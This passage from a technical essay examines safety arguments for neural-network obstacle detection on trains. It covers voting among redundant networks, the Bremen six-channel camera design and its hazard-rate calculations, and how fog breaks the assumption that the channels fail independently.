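Another way to check a network is to run several others on the same input. At the Safety Critical Systems Club's seminar in December 2025, Thomas and Philipp Jaß presented a system in which three differently designed networks each mark the track in the same image. The system either uses the most confident network's result for the whole image or takes a majority vote on each pixel. It also combines the networks' confidence values to detect likely errors. The abstract reports that majority voting can improve accuracy and that the combined confidence makes errors easier to detect, but gives no figures.

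The voting rule should depend on the task. A majority vote makes sense for marking the track, where false positives and false negatives both matter. For detecting people, it can do harm, because the system misses a person whenever two of the three networks do. If each network independently misses 10% of people, a majority vote misses 2.8%, whereas a system that brakes when any network detects someone misses only 0.1%. However, the safer rule also makes the train brake for every false detection by any of the three.

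Both figures assume that the networks fail independently, but three networks that share one camera image cannot fail independently when that image is bad. If 1% of people are invisible in the image, all three networks will miss them under either rule, and the safer rule's miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

### The Bremen argument for redundant cameras

Gleirscher and colleagues give each channel its own camera, processor and power supply, so the channels don't share an image. Each module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The full system has three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track.

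If all six channels have the assumed miss rate of 4% and fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the same obstacle is 0.04⁶, or about 4 in a billion. With two demands in 24 hours, the hazard rate is

(2/24) × 0.04⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the target of 10⁻⁷. (For a single module, the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error does not affect the result for the whole system.)

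The result depends far more on the channels failing independently than on the quality of the cameras. If each channel independently missed 10% of obstacles, the rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, which still meets the target. But even a rare shared cause of failure can push the rate above the target. At two demands in 24 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁷ allows all six channels to fail together in only 1.2 of every million demands, while each channel alone fails in 40,000 of every million. So at most about one in 33,000 of a channel's failures can have a cause that also makes the other five fail.

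The proposed test of whether channels rely on the same pixels cannot show that they fail independently, because two channels can use different pixels and still fail together. For example, one might recognise people by their heads and the other by their legs, and both would miss someone whose dark clothes blend into a hedge. Counting joint failures directly would be more convincing, but would require about 2.5 million encounters without a joint failure.

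Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that existing railway standards do not support their argument. EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults but not against the errors of an imperfectly trained network, so they turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) conclude in a longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, that freight trains and metros could be approved this way. They consider it infeasible for high-speed passenger trains because they know of no reliable error rates for cameras above 120 km/h. The regional train falls between these cases, as its speed is just within the limit but the Bremen target assumes a freight train, on which a collision endangers fewer people.

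### Six cameras in the same fog

Fog affects all six cameras at once, so the independence assumption fails in fog. The Bremen analysis relies on at least one channel in a module to detect the fog and trigger an emergency stop. The channel can detect it because successive images look identical and shapeless. The calculation therefore assumes a supervisor that reliably detects fog.

The proposed check would detect fog only if it were extremely thick. Suppose visibility is 200 m and the train is travelling at 80 km/h, a speed from which the Dutch train would need 247 m to stop. Sleepers 20 m ahead keep about three quarters of their contrast and shift position between images, so the images are neither identical nor shapeless, and the check would find nothing wrong. But a person 247 m ahead keeps only 2.5% of their contrast, so all six channels could miss the person and report a clear track.

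To see how good the supervisor would have to be, suppose that 1% of demands involve an obstacle in fog like this, and that all six channels miss half of those obstacles. Without a supervisor, the hazard rate is

(2/24) × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

or one dangerous failure every 2,400 hours. To bring this below 10⁻⁷, the supervisor may wrongly accept no more than one in about 4,200 of these encounters. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take roughly 12,500 independent encounters in fog without a missed rejection. In the runway experiment, image statistics let through about a quarter of the model's errors in medium fog, which is around a thousand times too many. Those were single images of runways, so the comparison is rough, but better tuning alone is unlikely to close such a gap.

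Adding a second fog detector helps only if it fails independently of the first. Two independent detectors that each miss 1.5% of foggy encounters would together come close to the required rate, but the assumption of independence has already failed for the cameras. A visibility sensor on the train complements an image check better than another camera would, because it measures the air directly, but both can miss a fog bank that begins 200 m ahead.

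The supervisor must guarantee that whenever it accepts a frame, the cameras can see at least as far as the train's stopping distance. It does not need to identify whether fog, rain, darkness or dirt has shortened the view. It could check for rails or mapped landmarks at the required distance and reject the frame if it cannot find them. A missing landmark would then slow the train, whereas a fog detector that failed to recognise fog would let it continue at full speed. Engineers would have to choose landmarks that disappear from view before people do, because a network might miss a person in dark clothes even when a high-contrast signal post beside them is visible.
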